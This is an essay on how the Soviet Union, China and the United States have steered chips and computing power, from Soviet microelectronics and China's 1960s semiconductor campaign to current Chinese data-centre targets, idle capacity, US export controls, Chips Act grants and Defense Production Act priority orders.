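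The American chip industry had also begun with military and space orders. The guidance computers of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft used integrated circuits when few civilian firms would pay for them. In the early 1960s the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made, but by the end of the decade commercial customers were buying most of them. The armed forces then benefited from improvements that commercial buyers were paying for. Alexander illustrates this with three fighter aircraft made by McDonnell-Douglas.

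| Aircraft | Decade of its technology | Engineering effort spent on software | Engineering effort spent on computer hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-4 | 1960s | 1% | 1% |
| F-15 | 1970s | 24% | 2% |
| F-18 | 1980s | 40% | 3% |

The aircraft came to depend on computers, yet the company and its subcontractors spent very little on hardware, mainly because a separate computer industry had already developed it. (Learning to write the software was painful. Alexander describes a decade or more of confusion, with high costs and unreliable systems.)

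Some Soviet chips did much better than the learning curve would suggest. The CPU Shack's *The History of Angstrem Memory IC's in the USSR* (2022) reports that Angstrem began mass-producing a 4-kilobit memory chip in 1975 and a 16-kilobit chip in 1978, each a year after Intel. The site is run by enthusiasts, and the CIA found adequate supplies of acceptable 16-kilobit chips only in mid-1980. Still, Zelenograd could evidently design and make advanced memory. The Soviet lag then grew. By late 1984, American and Japanese firms were producing 256-kilobit chips, which the CIA did not expect from Soviet factories until later in the decade. The learning curve therefore seems to explain the Soviet Union's failure to keep up better than it explains the initial lag.

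### China's chimney workshop and its satellite

China began with a conventional programme. Following the 1956 plan, physicists who had trained abroad set up a semiconductor course at Peking University, which produced more than 300 graduates within two years. In 1965 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences made the country's first integrated circuit, six years after Americans invented the device. These details come from The Fab's *All People Must Make Semiconductors*, which lists no sources, so its more colourful claims need some caution.

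In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies in the party and among the educated. Universities stopped admitting students, and Red Guards imprisoned or humiliated many of the physicists. The state then applied the backyard-furnace method to electronics. Under a slogan calling on the entire people to make semiconductors, officials opened production lines in grain mills, school workshops and barracks. In 1969 a Beijing workshop that had made household chimneys switched to transistors. Most of its sixty workers were housewives, who went to Tsinghua University each day for a forty-minute physics lesson before work.

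In 1977 the physicist Wang Shouwu said that China had more than 600 semiconductor plants. Together they made a tenth as many integrated circuits in a year as one large Japanese factory made in a month, or about three days of that factory's production. The number of plants, like the number of furnaces, was a misleading measure of the campaign's success.

During the same years, China's nuclear and space programmes met their main goals. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched a satellite in April 1970. A special committee under Zhou Enlai directed the nuclear work, and Zhou tried, not always successfully, to shield the scientists from the Red Guards. The nuclear programme had specialists, secure funding and political protection, while the chip campaign replaced specialists with beginners, so China is a poor test of whether concentrated effort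 can produce chips. The Soviet case is better evidence, because trained engineers in a favoured industry still fell behind.

Later Chinese governments had money and engineers but still struggled. By 1985 China had imported 24 second-hand production lines for about 1.3 billion yuan, and according to The Fab only one, at Wuxi, met its targets. In 1990 the government began a project to build a modern chip plant at Wuxi. Approvals went through more than a dozen ministries, and by the time the plant was ready in 1997 its technology was out of date.

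### Why did it work for bombs?

Alexander argues that the Soviet leadership could order its engineers to build an atomic bomb or an intercontinental missile but could not create a microelectronics industry the same way. For the bomb and the first long-range missiles, it set up special single-purpose bodies with direct access to the top leaders. Such a body can requisition what it needs from a known set of suppliers. Modern electronics draws on many small suppliers that keep changing, and the Soviet Union had few small firms. Around the late 1960s, only 15 per cent of Soviet enterprises had fewer than 50 employees, compared with 85 per cent in the United States and 95 per cent in Japan.

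The number of units matters too. A few dozen warheads can change a country's military position even if each is very expensive, but the same number of good processors might guide some missiles and still could not run a country's banks or supply an army with radios. The CIA judged that the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority projects that needed only a few, and that other users would face the shortages. It estimated that Soviet engineers built five to ten Elbrus machines a year, close to the American firm Cray's average of seven supercomputers, though the Elbrus was much less powerful.

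A memory chip could also be obsolete a few years after it appeared, whereas a bomb that worked in 1950 would still have worked in 1960. Special effort lets a country reach a fixed goal late and still have something valuable. But a country that is late in chips has to start on the next generation at once, with less income and experience than the leaders.

Electronics were also harder to inspect than bombs, because a faulty circuit could pass its tests and then fail at sea. In 1990 the chief military inspector of equipment for a Soviet missile cruiser admitted that his team missed many defects. Naval officers had refused to sign for some of the equipment, but the factories had shipped it anyway. When asked why the navy bought deficient equipment, the officers said it had no choice. Complex electronics had weakened military inspection, the one privilege that was supposed to keep military goods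 better than civilian ones. American intelligence calculated that the resource cost of Soviet weapons procurement had doubled in a decade, when the cost of making the same weapons in the United States would have risen by only about 15 per cent.

Western embargoes and Soviet secrecy offer another explanation. Computers were among the most tightly controlled Western exports, and Cappiello concludes that the controls widened the gap far more than anyone had expected. Secrecy within the Soviet Union kept engineers from learning about one another's work, so institutes solved the same problems separately. Both probably did serious harm, but neither easily explains why bombs succeeded and chips did not, since Western governments guarded nuclear secrets at least as closely and Soviet weapons laboratories were even more secretive. Embargoes and secrecy may have done more damage to electronics because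 the industry needed thousands of people to share small improvements. Some Western technology also got past the embargo. According to the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, Western technology was a major factor in Soviet advances in microelectronics and computers after the early 1970s.

Guo and Xu (2026) extend the argument about customers in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*. They argue that a party-state can mobilise resources for a single achievement such as Sputnik, the first satellite, but that an industrial revolution needs sustained demand, which they find only in advanced democratic capitalist economies. The Soviet record supports their point about demand, but South Korea's complicates their point about political systems. South Korea was a dictatorship with almost no chip industry in 1980, and fifteen years later it was setting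 the world standard for memory chips. Its government gave chip companies considerable help, but they sold their chips abroad, where customers could compare them with Japanese ones. State support therefore seems less of an obstacle than having the state as the main customer.

Zelenograd's later history is consistent with this. It remained a defence town until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. A few years later, an official at its Mikron factory told the Los Angeles Times that the plant made 250 million chips a year and exported 80 per cent of them, because Russian consumers could not yet afford much electronics (*Capitalist Spirit Sweeps Russia's Silicon Valley*).

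### How much did the arms race slow Soviet growth?

Soviet output grew by 5.2 per cent a year in the 1960s but by only 2 per cent in the early 1980s. Allen asks how much of this slowdown the arms race could explain. According to the CIA estimates he cites, military spending rose from 12 per cent of national income in the late 1960s to 16 per cent in the early 1980s. Investing the extra 4 per cent instead would have raised the investment rate from 36 to 40 per cent, too small a change to affect growth much.

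The loss of researchers may have mattered more. In the decade before 1985, the defence ministries took most of the technical staff added to research and development. The number of new products and processes introduced each year fell from the 1960s to 1985, with most of the decline in civilian industry. Even civilian programmes with priority suffered, such as natural gas in the 1970s. The civilian Nevskii works never built a reliable 25-megawatt compressor for the pipelines, and the most successful large Soviet compressor used a converted jet engine from the aviation ministry. The country also had to import nearly all the wide pipe for six new pipelines.

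Total factor productivity grew by 1.5 per cent a year in the 1960s, but by the early 1980s it was falling by 0.5 per cent a year. If the arms race caused this entire change of two percentage points, output would have grown by 4 per cent a year in the early 1980s without it, instead of 2 per cent. In his later summary, Allen attributes half of the fall in the growth of output per head to lower productivity growth, and calls that an upper bound on the effect of the arms race. It is an upper bound because other factors also lowered productivity.

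Allen himself puts much of the blame on bad investment. From the 1960s the government spent heavily on refitting old factories and developing remote Siberian oilfields and mines as those in the west ran down. In iron and steel, the capital stock grew by 55 per cent between 1975 and 1985, while output grew by 10 per cent. The military did not cause the old oilfields to run dry, and its demand for engineers does not explain why planners kept refitting obsolete steelworks instead of closing them. The arms race therefore probably caused well under half of the slowdown. Some economists would put its share lower still. Martin Weitzman argued that Soviet productivity growth had not fallen at all, and that adding more machines to a limited number of workers was bound to bring smaller returns.

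## How far does the Chinese state steer computing power today?

The Chinese government plans computing power but does not own all of it. It uses several instruments, some much closer to command than others. Ministries set national targets, state telecom companies run many of the data centres, and cities offer AI firms subsidies. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent decide for themselves how much to invest, though official rules increasingly push them towards Chinese chips.

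### The national computing network

In April 2026 China's leaders made computing power one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). The network grew out of a 2022 programme, Eastern Data, Western Computing. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main planning agency, chose eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres so that companies on the crowded coast could use machines in provinces with cheap power and land. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay in American Affairs, treats the programme as an exception in Chinese AI policy, because Beijing usually lets provinces compete but here gave them different roles.

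The industry ministry has since added a capacity target. Its plan for the information and communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), aims for 9,800 exaflops of AI computing by 2030, up from 1,590 in 2025. Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026) gives the same figure. The ministry wants builders to keep capacity "moderately ahead" of demand, adapt their systems to Chinese chips and use their machines more fully. But the plan sets no quotas for particular companies or provinces. In June, an NDRC spokesperson said market forces would play the decisive role, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026).

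The planned investment does not look like a Great Leap either. The ministry expects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure over the five years, barely more than the 3.7 trillion of the previous five, even though it wants new mobile and fibre networks and six times as much AI computing. Planners may expect each yuan to buy far more computing, or the total may leave out much private spending. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), an opinion column on China's 500 AI computing centres, puts the combined planned investment of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in 2026 at about 680 billion yuan, nearly nine-tenths of the plan's annual average for the whole industry.

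### The 2 trillion yuan programme

On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend around 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. The NDRC and other agencies were drafting a blueprint under which state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the centres, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026). A Reuters summary in The Standard says that the discussions were at an early stage and that Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* reports that Bloomberg's sources also expected the operators to link their centres into a single network by 2028 and government bonds to provide much of the money. Upgrades to the electricity grid could bring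 the cost to more than 5 trillion yuan.

*China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), a reply published the next day by the consultancy Trivium China, traces the figure to January 2025, when three government bodies issued guidelines on data infrastructure and officials projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. Trivium also considers the sum small, because it comes to roughly $60 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the largest American cloud companies were due to invest in 2026.

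Trivium is probably right that the amount does not signal a sudden escalation. But officials in 2025 were predicting how much investment their guidelines would prompt, while Bloomberg's sources described a draft programme with named operators, bond finance and a quota for Chinese technology. Those details were new, if the sources were correct and the draft survives. Even then, the programme would average 400 billion yuan a year, well below what the three private companies plan to spend in 2026.

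### Who gets the Chinese chips?

The Chinese state steers computing power most forcefully through its rules on chips. In August 2025 the government began requiring data centres to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware. By November it had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that received any state money. Projects less than 30 per cent complete reportedly had to remove any Nvidia, AMD and Intel parts already installed. The November rule is a condition of state funding, so a company can avoid it by building with its own money, though American export controls limit what it can buy abroad.

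China does not yet make enough chips to meet the demand these rules create. According to second-hand figures from 赛格大道, SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, can produce about 2.6 million AI chips a year on its most advanced production lines, while Chinese customers want at least 4.2 million. Huawei gets about 43 per cent of this capacity, the chip designer Cambricon gets 11 per cent, and more than ten other firms share the rest. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad.

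It is unclear who decides how to divide SMIC's output. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025, citing unnamed people, that officials had begun to intervene and were putting Huawei first, but no published order confirms this. If the report is accurate, Huawei's treatment is the closest parallel in Chinese AI policy to the priority Soviet military plants had in receiving supplies.

A purchasing quota could have a similar effect without any such order. Suppose state-backed centres wanted half of the 4.2 million chips and bought 80 per cent of theirs from Chinese makers. They would take about 1.7 million of the 2.6 million available, leaving 0.9 million for private companies that wanted 2.1 million. The companies would have to import the rest, do without or rent computing abroad.

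Many Chinese developers already rent computing power abroad. An engineer in China can run code on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, where, according to 赛格大道, Chinese investors account for a third of the $49 billion invested in data centres in Johor state. Washington has been closing off this access. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) cites a brokerage report that leading model developers now plan to adopt Huawei and Alibaba chips faster. This will increase competition for the same production lines until SMIC and other manufacturers can expand. Investors are optimistic about expansion, and some expect Huawei's monthly output of its newest chips to rise from tens of thousands to more than 100,000.

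### Funds, vouchers and cheap electricity

The state also uses money to influence decisions that companies still make for themselves. The government's main chip investment fund raised 344 billion yuan in its third round in 2024. In its *Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing Industry*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the government also wanted domestic semiconductors to replace imports faster in 2025 and 2026. The finance and industry ministries oversee a separate AI fund, which started with 60 billion yuan. Provinces usually have to put in their own money to get national funds, according to *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. The state-owned Bank of China has announced plans to provide another 1 trillion yuan of finance for AI companies and their suppliers.

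Cities issue computing vouchers, which the NDRC began to encourage in December 2023. The city typically refunds 30 to 60 per cent of what an AI firm spends on renting time in a data centre. Most vouchers are worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou, home of the AI company DeepSeek, has offered up to $1.1 million. Beijing refunds 40 per cent of the cost of using Chinese chips and 30 per cent for foreign ones, so a bill of 1 million yuan costs the firm 600,000 yuan on Chinese chips and 700,000 on foreign ones. At those rates, Chinese chips are cheaper for the same work even if they do up to 14 per cent less work per yuan before the subsidy.

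Electricity subsidies are also local. 张 and 徐 describe how Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze, subsidises both computing and the power it uses. The city has paid out just over half of its 2 billion yuan investment fund, giving priority to electricity and computing infrastructure.

Officials join this competition partly because visible achievements in industries that Beijing favours can help their careers. An official whose city has no AI project to show may have worse career prospects, so local governments face more pressure to build than companies, which lose only a discount if they turn down a voucher.

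### Do exaflops behave like tonnes of steel?

China's official capacity figures have risen very quickly. The first figure in the table is an estimate by the market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur, which 谷 reported. The second comes from *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by the state research institute CAICT. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the official total for the end of 2025, China Daily gives the total for March 2026, and Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the total for June.

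| Date | AI computing capacity (exaflops) |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 725 |
| June 2025 | 788 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 |

The 2030 target for computing capacity is cautious compared with China's targets of 1958. It requires growth of about 44 per cent a year from the end of 2025, whereas capacity rose by 177 per cent in the year to June 2026. The amount added every six months would still have to rise from about 600 exaflops to about 850.

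But capacity grew by only about 60 exaflops in the first half of 2025, then by 800 in the second. New data centres may explain the jump, but officials may also have started counting more existing machines. IDC and Inspur had expected 1,037 exaflops by the end of the year, about a third less than the official figure.

An exaflop is also a less stable unit than a tonne, because the same chip can do many more calculations a second if each number has fewer digits. CAICT counted its 788 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, a medium precision common in AI, and the official growth rate is consistent with that starting point. Shilov reports that Huawei advertises a cluster of 15,488 new chips that scales to 120 exaflops. Eighteen such clusters, with about 280,000 chips, would nominally match the whole country's capacity in June 2026. Yet Huawei alone had sold about 1.5 million of its older AI chips by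 March 2026. The new chips are better, but much of their apparent advantage is probably due to lower precision.

Earlier Chinese targets also suggest that officials changed how they count computing power. A 2023 plan, translated by CSET, aimed for more than 300 exaflops of total computing power by 2025, with 35 per cent of it, or about 105 exaflops, for AI. The official result for AI was fifteen times as high. Investment in AI boomed in those years, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large an overshoot.

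Steel output figures counted finished metal, though some of it was bad. Exaflops measure the calculating capacity of equipment, so they are more like a count of furnaces. The nearest equivalent to a tonne of steel would be an hour of useful work by a chip. None of the 13 headline indicators in the ministry's plan measures such work or how much of the capacity is in use. The plan mentions utilisation only in its general instructions.

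### Horinger and Colossus 2

Independent researchers can check some of this capacity with satellite images. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, covers a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia where the authorities had demolished villages to make room for data centres. The researchers counted rooftop cooling units to work out how much power the buildings could use. They found four buildings suited to AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, and saw signs of operation at three. From Huawei's chip sales at the time each building opened, they estimated that the three contained about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

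Together these chips have the capacity of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, which would lower the figure to between 5 and 6 per cent. Of the other Chinese sites Epoch AI has examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

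An H100 can perform almost a thousandth of an exaflop in 16-bit arithmetic. Colossus 2 would therefore have about 1,460 exaflops, or two-thirds of the official total for all of China. If the Chinese figure also uses 16-bit arithmetic throughout, China has a great deal of computing power, but it is spread across much smaller centres. Small centres can answer users' questions and adapt existing models, but training the largest models usually takes tens of thousands of chips working together. A national total adds small centres and large clusters together as if they were interchangeable.

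Huawei is unlikely to close the gap with Nvidia quickly. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 4% as much total computing capacity as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful.

### Idle machines in a shortage

In November 2025 CAICT reported that some AI computing centres were much busier than others, with particular weakness at those built by local governments and state investment companies. It said the industry was moving away from putting construction ahead of operation. Other figures suggest that this shift was far from complete. 赛格大道 cites CAICT data showing that the country's AI chips supplied 3.8 billion hours of computing in 2025, of which customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 per cent. An Inspur research institute puts average use at about 30 per cent. One computing park in western China filled less than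 a fifth of a new hall built for 100,000 Chinese chips.

The industry ministry gives a much higher figure. According to Xinhua, it says computing facilities nationwide were at 71.4 per cent utilisation in June 2026. Xinhua does not explain how the ministry measured this.

These figures may describe different machines. A chip available all year supplies 8,760 hours, so 3.8 billion hours would come from about 430,000 chips. By IDC's count, which CAICT cites, customers in China bought more than 2.7 million AI chips in 2024 alone. The 36.8 per cent figure therefore probably covers only a small part of the country's capacity, perhaps the part that centres offer for rent. Alibaba's chief executive says hardly any chips in his company's cloud are idle.

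The figures may also measure different stages of use. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), the data-centre manager Zheng Zheng explains that a chip can be in its rack without a customer, or have a customer and do no useful work. Even a busy chip falls well short of its theoretical speed. CAICT considers 40 to 50 per cent good when training a model. If customers used 36.8 per cent of the available hours and reached that speed, they would get 15 to 18 per cent of the calculations that the capacity figures imply. (Companies in other countries also fall well short of theoretical speeds, so only part of this loss is due to Chinese policy.)

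Zheng says that a surplus and a shortage of computing power exist at the same time. Model developers want large clusters for training, while local centres may have a few hundred chips that the developers' software does not support. Demand is high at peak hours, but machines sit idle at night, and places with cheap electricity often have few customers.

Local targets make the mismatch worse. 赛格大道 argues that the central government asked for the ability to do advanced computing without foreign technology, and that local officials turned this into a building project. Their superiors judge them by investment and the number of racks and petaflops, whereas companies care about reliability and the cost of each task. By this account, racks sit empty because officials followed their instructions too closely. In 2024 local bodies invited bids for 458 computing projects, and even Dong'e, a county in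 Shandong, planned a 1.5 billion yuan centre. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 named AI as a priority in their current five-year plans and 113 named chips.

The rush to build data centres repeats the mistake of the backyard furnaces, but state institutes, company executives and columnists can now discuss the idle centres openly. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, has compared the rush with laying motorways before there is any traffic. Xi Jinping asked at a party conference in July 2025 whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. A few months later, CAICT advised local governments to avoid "rushing in" and duplicating projects. Building continued despite these warnings, and in July 2026 Qingyang, in Gansu province, started work on a 5.1 billion yuan centre.

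Demand is growing quickly and may fill some of the empty centres. AI models in China processed about 500 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December 2025, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026). Official capacity rose by 37 per cent in the same six months. Better software could explain part of the difference, but chips are probably also being used more. Growing demand does not help a centre that has racks but no chips, and chips lose value as newer ones appear, so a year without customers is expensive.

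### Failed projects and the cost of industrial policy

Some local projects fail before they open. Wuhan Hongxin, or HSMC, set out in 2017 to build an advanced chip plant for about 128 billion yuan. It hired a former research chief of TSMC and bought a Dutch lithography machine, then pledged the new machine as collateral for a bank loan. The money ran out, a district government took over in 2020, and the company dismissed its staff the next year without having produced a chip. In early 2026, work stopped at a computing centre in Guangzhou when one of the companies involved ran out of cash. These failures show that the budget constraint is softer in some places than others. Officials were too willing to back HSMC at the start, but they did not keep funding it for decades, as Soviet planners might have done.

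Many local computing centres belong to investment companies that cities set up to borrow on their behalf. According to 赛格大道, these companies are already deep in debt, and more losses would worsen local finances. The public would then bear the cost gradually, through higher local debts or poorer services.

No one has separated out the cost of China's AI policy, but in a 2025 working paper the IMF economists Daniel Garcia-Macia, Siddharth Kothari and Yifan Tao estimated the cost of its industrial policy as a whole. They put the main fiscal tools, such as subsidies, tax breaks and cheap land and credit, at about 4 per cent of national output a year. Using a model, they also estimated that industrial policy lowers total factor productivity by about 1.2 per cent by moving labour and capital away from their most productive uses.

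That is a lasting loss in a very large economy, but it is much smaller than the one-third fall in productivity outside farming that Cheremukhin and colleagues estimated for the Soviet Union between 1928 and 1933. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Soviet estimate includes the chaos of collectivisation, while the IMF figure isolates the effect of policy. The IMF figure also leaves out any benefit from security of supply, which is one of the Chinese government's main reasons for wanting its own chips.

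### Civilian and military uses

Much of the policy aims to get AI into ordinary use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published AI Plus, a plan to bring AI into 70 per cent of activity in six areas by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. The areas include science, industry and public administration. The plan does not mention the United States. In its computing plan, the industry ministry also promises affordable computing for small firms and wider use of digital technology in schools, medicine and care for the elderly. Unlike the Soviet directives of 1927, these plans do not put defence first.

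Current use looks mostly commercial. In a breakdown that CAICT cites, internet companies account for 53 per cent of AI computing use, services for 18 per cent and government for 9 per cent. Telecoms, manufacturing, education and finance account for 4 per cent each. The breakdown leaves the remaining 4 per cent unlabelled and has no separate entry for the armed forces.

The army may use more computing power than these statistics show. Some military computing may take place in closed facilities that the statistics don't cover, or a contractor's work may be counted under industry, much as Soviet statistics counted weapons in group A. The ministry's plan mentions the military once, when it calls for more technical standards that the armed forces and civilians can share in fields that include computing networks. Shared standards would make it easier for the army to use civilian data centres. There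 is no public figure for how much of China's 2,185 exaflops the army uses now or could requisition in a crisis.

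## How far does the United States government steer AI hardware?

The American government has no national target for computing power like China's 9,800 exaflops, and private companies choose most of the sites, chips and customers. Officials influence those choices more narrowly. They forbid some sales abroad, pay part of the cost of chip factories, and can use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to put government orders ahead of all others. So far they have used export bans far more than priority orders.

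### Forbidding sales abroad

Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The policy has often changed direction. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, but relented after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as wanting Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The remark angered officials in Beijing, who told Chinese developers not to buy the chips.

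The latest rule tightens the controls again, this time on overseas data centres that rent American chips to Chinese companies. The bureau filed it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that sellers now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

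The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Doubling the speed by halving the precision therefore leaves the score unchanged, which avoids one problem with counting exaflops. In 16-bit arithmetic the threshold is 0.75 exaflops, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger.

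Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over linked sites. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after its chips have arrived. Centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of whom the buyer serves. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for. The rule's stated purpose is to keep chips from China, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

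The government was divided over how strict to be. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the treasury secretary had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security pointedly says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

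Export controls probably increase the supply of AI chips in the United States without the government ordering anyone to provide them. While chips are scarce, a seller that loses a Chinese customer will often sell to an American cloud company instead.

### First claim for American buyers

Some members of Congress wanted to make this preference explicit. The GAIN AI Act, which the Republican senator Jim Banks proposed in 2025, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before they could get a licence to sell them to China or another embargoed country. The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill. White House officials opposed it, and Nvidia lobbied against it, saying that its foreign sales did not deprive American customers of anything. House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final bill that December.

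In January 2026, the next month, the Commerce Department adopted a weaker version when it set conditions on sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Trump had already agreed to allow sales of the chip, which is much more powerful than the H20. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders. For any given chip, they could also send China no more than half the computing capacity they sold in the United States.

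Neither proposal sets priorities among American buyers. A rule that puts Microsoft ahead of Alibaba would not help a university that cannot afford Nvidia's prices. The Soviet priority system determined which domestic factories went short of supplies, whereas these proposals let the market determine which American buyers go without chips.

### Grants, shares, tariffs and land

The Chips Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States, and created a tax credit worth 25 per cent of what they invest. A 2025 law raised the credit to 35 per cent for factories that begin construction by the end of 2026. The grants covered a fairly small share of the cost. TSMC won $6.6 billion towards factories in Arizona that it expected to cost more than $65 billion. In March 2025 it raised its planned investment to $165 billion without a new grant, while Trump was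 threatening tariffs on imported chips. Demand for AI chips was also booming, so it is hard to tell how much either the subsidy or the threat contributed.

In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 9.9 per cent of Intel, the largest American company that makes its own advanced processors, for $8.9 billion. All the money came from grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, including $3.2 billion for a programme to make chips for the military. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. However, it can buy another 5 per cent of the company at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority control of its factories. That makes it more expensive for Intel to abandon manufacturing, which some investors wanted it to do.

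The government's one-tenth stake in Intel may also soften the company's budget constraint by making a rescue more likely, since the government would lose money and be embarrassed if Intel failed. The stake also gives the government a reason to press other companies to use Intel's factories. Intel can be much less sure of a rescue than Soviet steelworks could, because the state owned them outright.

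Trump's chip tariff of January 2026 was much narrower than he had threatened. It charged 25 per cent on a few advanced chips, including H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China, and exempted chips for American data centres. A tariff meant to bring chipmaking home would ideally cover data-centre imports, because they are so large. The administration evidently did not want to make the AI build-out more expensive while American fabs were still under construction.

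The government was also trying to help data-centre builders directly. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, made more than 90 recommendations, including faster permits, a larger electricity grid and exports of American chips and models to allied countries. It set no target for computing capacity. On the same day, Trump ordered officials to shorten environmental reviews for large data centres and to find federal land for them. The Energy Department offered four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, where private developers would pay for the buildings and machines.

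The Genesis Mission, which the president launched in November 2025, comes closer to a state programme. The Energy Department is using its seventeen national laboratories and their supercomputers to build an AI platform for science. But Benson Pham, a political science graduate, points out in the Alexander Hamilton Society essay *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* that the mission has no means of coordinating private companies. Pham wants Congress to charter a consortium to coordinate them, partly on the model of SEMATECH, in which fourteen American chip companies and the Pentagon shared an annual research budget of $200 million from the late 1980s. Company representatives would hold most of the seats on the new consortium's board, so even this proposal for stronger direction would leave companies to decide what to build.

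### How a priority order works

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers of command, including the power to put government orders first and to allocate scarce materials. It also provides a fund for expanding production. The original act let the government requisition property and control prices and wages as well, but Congress allowed those powers to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

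A priority order, officially a "rated order", looks much like an ordinary contract. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, says it must contain a priority rating, specific quantities and delivery dates, a statement naming the regulation, and an authorised signature. The two ratings are DO and DX. Under the procurement rule *511.602 General*, DX orders take precedence over DO orders, and both take precedence over unrated orders. The Pentagon keeps DX for its most urgent programmes.

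Suppose a factory in Texas can assemble 1,000 AI servers this month and has promised 900 of them to cloud companies. The Pentagon then places a DO order for 300. The factory must deliver those first, so the cloud companies receive 700 and wait for the other 200. If the Pentagon also placed a DX order for 800, the DO order would be cut to 200 and the cloud companies would get nothing that month. But a rated order takes preference only as far as needed to meet its delivery date, so if the factory had enough spare capacity before then, nobody would have to wait.

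The server maker must also apply the rating to its own orders for processors and circuit boards, and its suppliers must do the same with theirs. *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), which the American chip foundry SkyWater Technology wrote for its suppliers, warns that wilful violations can bring a fine of $10,000 and a year in prison, or up to $50,000 and three years under related laws. The government can also ask a court to make a supplier stop all other work until it has filled the rated orders.

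The supply chain for AI chips extends outside the United States. American law could make Nvidia hand over finished processors it holds, but it does not oblige TSMC's fabs in Taiwan to make more of them or a South Korean company to supply the memory. An American official would need the help of foreign companies and their governments, whereas a Soviet planner could send an order to nearly every factory that mattered.

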